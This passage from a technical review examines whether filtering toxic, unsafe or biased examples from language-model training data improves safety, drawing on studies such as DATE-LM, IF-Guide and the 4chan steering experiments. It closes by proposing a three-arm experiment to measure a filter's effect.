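Jiao and colleagues also tested real filters. Each method removed the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe, and the researchers retrained the models on the rest. One method was the guard model WildGuard. Another, LESS, estimates how each training example would change the model's parameters, and looks for examples whose effect resembles that of known unsafe ones. GradSafe also compares effects on parameters, while Rep-Sim compares the model's internal representations of the texts. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

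| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| No added unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |
| 30 removed by WildGuard | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| 30 removed by LESS | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| 30 removed by GradSafe | 30.7% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| 30 removed by Rep-Sim | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |

Some of these results are hard to believe. On ToxicChat, removing 30 examples seems to have worked better than leaving out all 97 unsafe ones. On JailbreakBench, two of the filters seem to have made the model less safe. Across the three models, 8 of the 36 results after retraining were worse than with no filter. Chance probably explains much of this, but the study includes no models retrained after removing 30 random examples, so we can't tell how much.

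Jiao and colleagues conclude that LESS improves safety more than the other methods, even though WildGuard was better at finding unsafe examples. But LESS may have had an unfair advantage. It chose what to remove by comparing the training data with 30 or 10 reference examples, and the size of the tests suggests that the researchers measured safety on prompts from those same examples.

LESS often mistook safe refusals for unsafe examples because the two were similar in style. When the researchers added safe refusals to the training data, LESS's average detection score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.627 to 0.372, while WildGuard's barely changed (0.827 to 0.817). A developer who relied on LESS could delete the responses that teach the model to decline harmful requests. The researchers didn't retrain any models in this setting, so the effect on safety is unknown.

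*DATE-LM* calls this task "toxicity/bias filtering", but its safety score measures compliance with harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether removing insults makes a model more polite or whether removing stereotypes makes it less biased. The share of unsafe examples in *DATE-LM* was about forty times the share of Alpaca-GPT4 responses that scored above 0.5 on Perspective. Removing 13 responses from Alpaca-GPT4 might have no measurable effect.

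### Toxicity can rise without toxic examples

A model can become more toxic after fine-tuning on data that contains almost nothing to filter out. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six small chat models, already instruction-tuned by their developers, on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instruction examples. They then gave each model 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 chosen for being severely toxic, and counted the outputs that a hate speech classifier flagged.

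| Model | Pretrained only | Developer's chat version | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

Dolly isn't meant to contain toxic text, so toxicity most likely rose because further tuning weakened the developers' safety training. A toxicity filter would have had little to remove from Dolly and probably wouldn't have prevented the rise.

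These models are old, and a hate speech classifier misses insults that don't target a group. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found a similar problem in GPT-4o-mini, which produced a death threat and a crude sexual insult after fine-tuning on Dolly, though it had shown no such behavior before.

A developer can't judge a filter by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. Even if toxicity rises, the filter may have helped, because the rise might have been larger without it.

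### Refusals

Neither *DATE-LM* nor the Dolly study measured needless refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request. Filtering could cause them, depending on what happens to the flagged responses.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding about 5% refusals of toxic prompts to the training data was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of such prompts. If this result holds for a developer's model, adding good refusals may do more for safety than removing unsafe responses.

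It also means that bad refusals could do a lot of damage. If the developer in the earlier example of 100,000 responses replaced every flagged response with a refusal, nearly 5% of the dataset would be refusals of requests whose original answers were fine.

Refusals also affect how toxic a model seems. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 prompts and 18 answers are toxic, while another answers only 600 and 12 are toxic. The second model gives a third fewer toxic answers per prompt, but the rate per answer is 2% for both. A developer should report both toxicity rates, along with the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

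### Early experiments with pretraining data

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective. They then had each model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times and measured how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5:

| Training data | Share of C4 kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
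|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Filtering clearly reduced toxicity by this measure, but it was wasteful. Only about 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so even the mildest filter removed about 25 documents for every one that scored that high. Training on unfiltered data and then filtering the model's outputs worked better than the strictest training filter, with a toxicity rate of 5% compared with 31%.

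The researchers also had people rate the toxicity of the continuations. Average human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the improvement was real. However, after strong detoxification, raters often disagreed with the remaining high scores. The models also became worse at predicting text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar harm with several detoxification methods. The treated models became worse at continuing text in African American English and tended to avoid mentioning minority groups. The cause was the same link between identity terms and toxic labels that leads filters to remove harmless text about those groups.

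Filtering can also affect more general abilities. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that removing toxic pretraining data made models worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. A chatbot trained on few insults may have trouble explaining why one is offensive, which is a drawback if it has to handle abusive users.

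### Can toxic pretraining data make a model easier to detoxify?

Li and colleagues suspected that filtering might make later safety training less effective. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for its abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan data from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, training each version twice.

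Before any further training, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan data rose to 20%. The researchers then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering and direct preference optimization (DPO). Steering shifts some of the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Lower scores on both benchmarks below mean less toxicity, and lower loss means the model predicts ordinary web text better.

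| Method | 4chan share | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| Fine-tuning | 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
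| Medium steering | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model at first, but every method left it less toxic than the clean model treated the same way. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose at higher shares. Strong steering also reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack more in the 10% model (from 82% to 38.5%) than in the clean one (from 80% to 46%).

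Li and colleagues explain this in terms of how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to put them in, so their directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the unit vector for concept $i$, its entanglement is

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A concept's overlap with other concepts is zero if its direction is perpendicular to all of theirs, and close to 1 if it nearly coincides with one of them. If a model is trained on little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with that of an unrelated concept, so steering away from one would disturb the other. Training on more toxic examples should make the direction for toxicity more distinct.

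They first tested this on a tiny model with four dimensions and twelve artificial patterns to learn. As they added examples of a rare pattern, its entanglement fell. They then trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic text from the Olmo models' activations. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model with 25% 4chan data than for the clean one, and more parts of the 4chan model yielded especially accurate classifiers. This fits the explanation, though they measured entanglement only in the tiny model.

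The practical advantage is smaller than the title suggests. Steering makes the model worse at predicting text, so a fair comparison needs models with similar loss, such as the clean model with strong steering (2.88) and the 10% model with medium steering (2.85). Of these two, the 10% model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

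Ordinary fine-tuning, the method closest to instruction tuning, gained only about two points from the 4chan data. The study also lacks a model trained on the same amount of extra text from a harmless forum, so it's hard to separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of adding another source of informal writing.

The findings don't justify leaving toxic responses in an instruction-tuning dataset. In the experiment, the toxic text came before detoxification, whereas toxic responses in fine-tuning data appear during the stage meant to teach the model how to behave.

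### Training against toxic tokens

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) also keeps toxic text in the training data, but trains the model not to produce it. It uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how giving a training example more weight would change a particular output.

Removing the most influential examples worked poorly. Removing up to 10% of the training data lowered toxicity by at most 10%, and removing half lowered it by 33% while making the model much worse at predicting text. Many of the highest-scoring documents were full of common words and punctuation that had nothing to do with toxicity.

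The researchers therefore scored individual tokens by their influence on toxic text minus their influence on harmless text. They gave priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, included the tokens on either side, and stopped at 2% of all tokens. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens in a document, the training loss is

$$\ell = -\sum_{t \notin T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{t \in T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

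The first sum is the usual loss. The second has the opposite sign, so the total loss falls when the model gives the selected tokens a lower probability. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1.

For Pythia-1B, they measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, using the classifier Detoxify and another classifier trained to recognize implicit toxicity:

| Method | Toxic by Detoxify | Toxic by the second classifier | Perplexity |
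|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 56% | 18.7 |
| Word list filter | 45% | 46% | 18.5 |
| Detoxify filter | 36% | 41% | 18.6 |
| IF-Guide | 7% | 23% | 22.2 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so IF-Guide, unlike the filters, clearly made the model worse at this. Applying IF-Guide after pretraining raised perplexity much less, by at most 0.5%.

In both Coalson and colleagues' study and Li and colleagues' study, models trained on toxic text and then discouraged from producing it did better than models whose training data had less of it. Coalson and colleagues argue that their models avoid learning toxic concepts, whereas Li and colleagues want a model to learn those concepts well. But when Coalson and colleagues reversed a direction inside their model that was linked to toxicity, every prompt produced toxic text. Their model had evidently learned enough about toxicity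 to suppress it, which is closer to what Li and colleagues want.

Applying IF-Guide's loss to instruction data would be risky without further tests. A villain's insult in a story could count as toxic text, and the penalty would then make the model less likely to write villains.

### Gender bias: removing examples or adding them

Removing examples is an inefficient way to correct an imbalance. In the invented set of 100 stories about engineers and nurses, deleting stories until each job had equal numbers of men and women would remove 44 about male engineers and 42 about female nurses, leaving only 14. Adding 44 stories about female engineers and 42 about male nurses would also equalize the numbers, while keeping all the original stories.

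Some indirect evidence suggests that adding examples works. Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, had models complete sentences about workers, such as "The nurse was". Each sentence was meant to include both an agentic word, such as "confident", and a communal one, such as "caring". After Mahesh fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 750 balanced sentences, 99.87% of its completions included both. DPO with 750 pairs of balanced and unbalanced sentences reached only about 4.5%.

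Mahesh also filtered completions from other models, keeping those with at least one word of either kind, and concluded that filtering can't correct a skewed distribution. The published figures don't support this conclusion well. All of GPT-4o's filtered completions should have contained such a word, but only 12.75% did, so that figure probably describes the completions before filtering. The study also filtered model outputs, not training data.

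The 750 fine-tuning sentences came from 18 templates, so the model may mostly have learned to write similar sentences. None of the prompts mentioned gender, and the test didn't measure whether the model describes men and women differently. The result shows that a few hundred examples can teach a model to combine two kinds of description, but not that they make the model fair.

A developer should test the trained model for gender bias even if the training data looks unbiased. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that a model can acquire bias from text that a content screen does not flag.

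### Filtering and grading with the same tool

If a developer uses the same classifier to filter the data and to test the trained model, any toxicity it fails to recognize passes both checks. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. In their review, 29 papers used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. They point out that a model can inherit Perspective's errors and still score well, because the test has the same errors.

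An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a dataset has 600 openly abusive responses and 400 politely contemptuous ones. A classifier recognizes 90% of the first kind and 5% of the second, so filtering removes 540 and 20. If the trained model's toxic outputs fall in proportion, and the classifier recognizes the same shares of them as before, these are the results:

| | Before filtering | After filtering | Reduction |
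|---|---|---|---|
| Openly abusive | 600 | 60 | 90% |
| Politely contemptuous | 400 | 380 | 5% |
| All toxic outputs | 1,000 | 440 | 56% |
| Outputs the classifier flags | 560 | 73 | 87% |

The classifier reports an 87% reduction when the true figure is 56%. Nearly all the remaining toxicity is of the kind it can't detect.

*IF-Guide* shows a similar gap. Its plain toxicity filter, which used Detoxify, cut toxicity by 40% when measured with Detoxify but by only 27% when measured with the second classifier. The IF-Guide method, which also used Detoxify to choose its examples of toxic text, cut toxicity by 89% and 59% respectively. Part of the gap is probably due to implicit toxicity being harder to remove, rather than to circularity.

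Shao and colleagues' rewriting method has the same problem. The share of prompts that led GPT-2 XL to write something toxic, as scored by Detoxify, fell from 54% to 18%, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 31.8% to 30.8%. But the model also became more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs in its output falling from 0.43 to 0.22. A developer who checked only toxicity and general knowledge would have missed this.

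A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so Detoxify would be a poor check on Perspective. A better check is to have people rate a sample of outputs without knowing which model produced them.

### A test with three arms

To measure a filter's effect, a developer can fine-tune the same model on three versions of the dataset:

- the unfiltered data
- the filtered data
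- the data after removing the same number of responses at random

The random-removal arm is needed because a smaller dataset can change a model whatever its content. If $\bar{m}_U$, $\bar{m}_F$ and $\bar{m}_R$ are the average results for the unfiltered, filtered and random-removal arms, the total effect splits into two parts:

$$\bar{m}_F - \bar{m}_U = (\bar{m}_F - \bar{m}_R) + (\bar{m}_R - \bar{m}_U)$$

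The first part is the effect of removing the flagged responses rather than random ones, and the second is the effect of having less data. The random removals should match the filter's deletions in task type, language and length. If the filter mostly removes stories and the random arm mostly loses short factual answers, the comparison will partly measure the loss of stories. A developer who plans to rewrite flagged responses, or replace them with refusals, should test that in a separate arm.

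All the arms should start from a pretrained model without instruction tuning. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) does this because the safety training of released chat models is usually secret and their behavior varies widely. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, for example, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. A developer who intends to fine-tune a particular chat model should repeat the test on that model, since the Dolly results show that fine-tuning may weaken its existing safety training.

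Each arm also needs several training runs, because chance differences between runs can look like an effect of the filter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* trained five similar models on Alpaca to measure this variation. Five runs per arm is a reasonable start, with a new random removal each time. The developer should compare each arm's average across runs, since generating more responses from one trained model doesn't show how another run would turn out.

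The tests need far more prompts than *DATE-LM* seems to have used. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 32.0% and 40.7% requires about 475 prompts per arm. The same chance of detecting a fall in toxicity from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300 per arm. Both figures are minimums because they assume one response per prompt and ignore variation between training runs.

The prompts should include both ordinary requests and attempts to provoke the model, because a filter might help with only one of them. They should also cover harmless requests that sound dangerous, gender-swapped pairs, and the subjects from which the filter removed the most responses.

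If a dataset is small and has very few toxic responses, the filtered and random-removal arms may show no difference in toxicity. That could mean the filter has no useful effect or the test is too small to detect one, so the developer should publish the confidence interval for the difference. If the interval rules out any worthwhile reduction in toxicity and the filtered model is worse on some subjects, the developer should keep most of the flagged responses.
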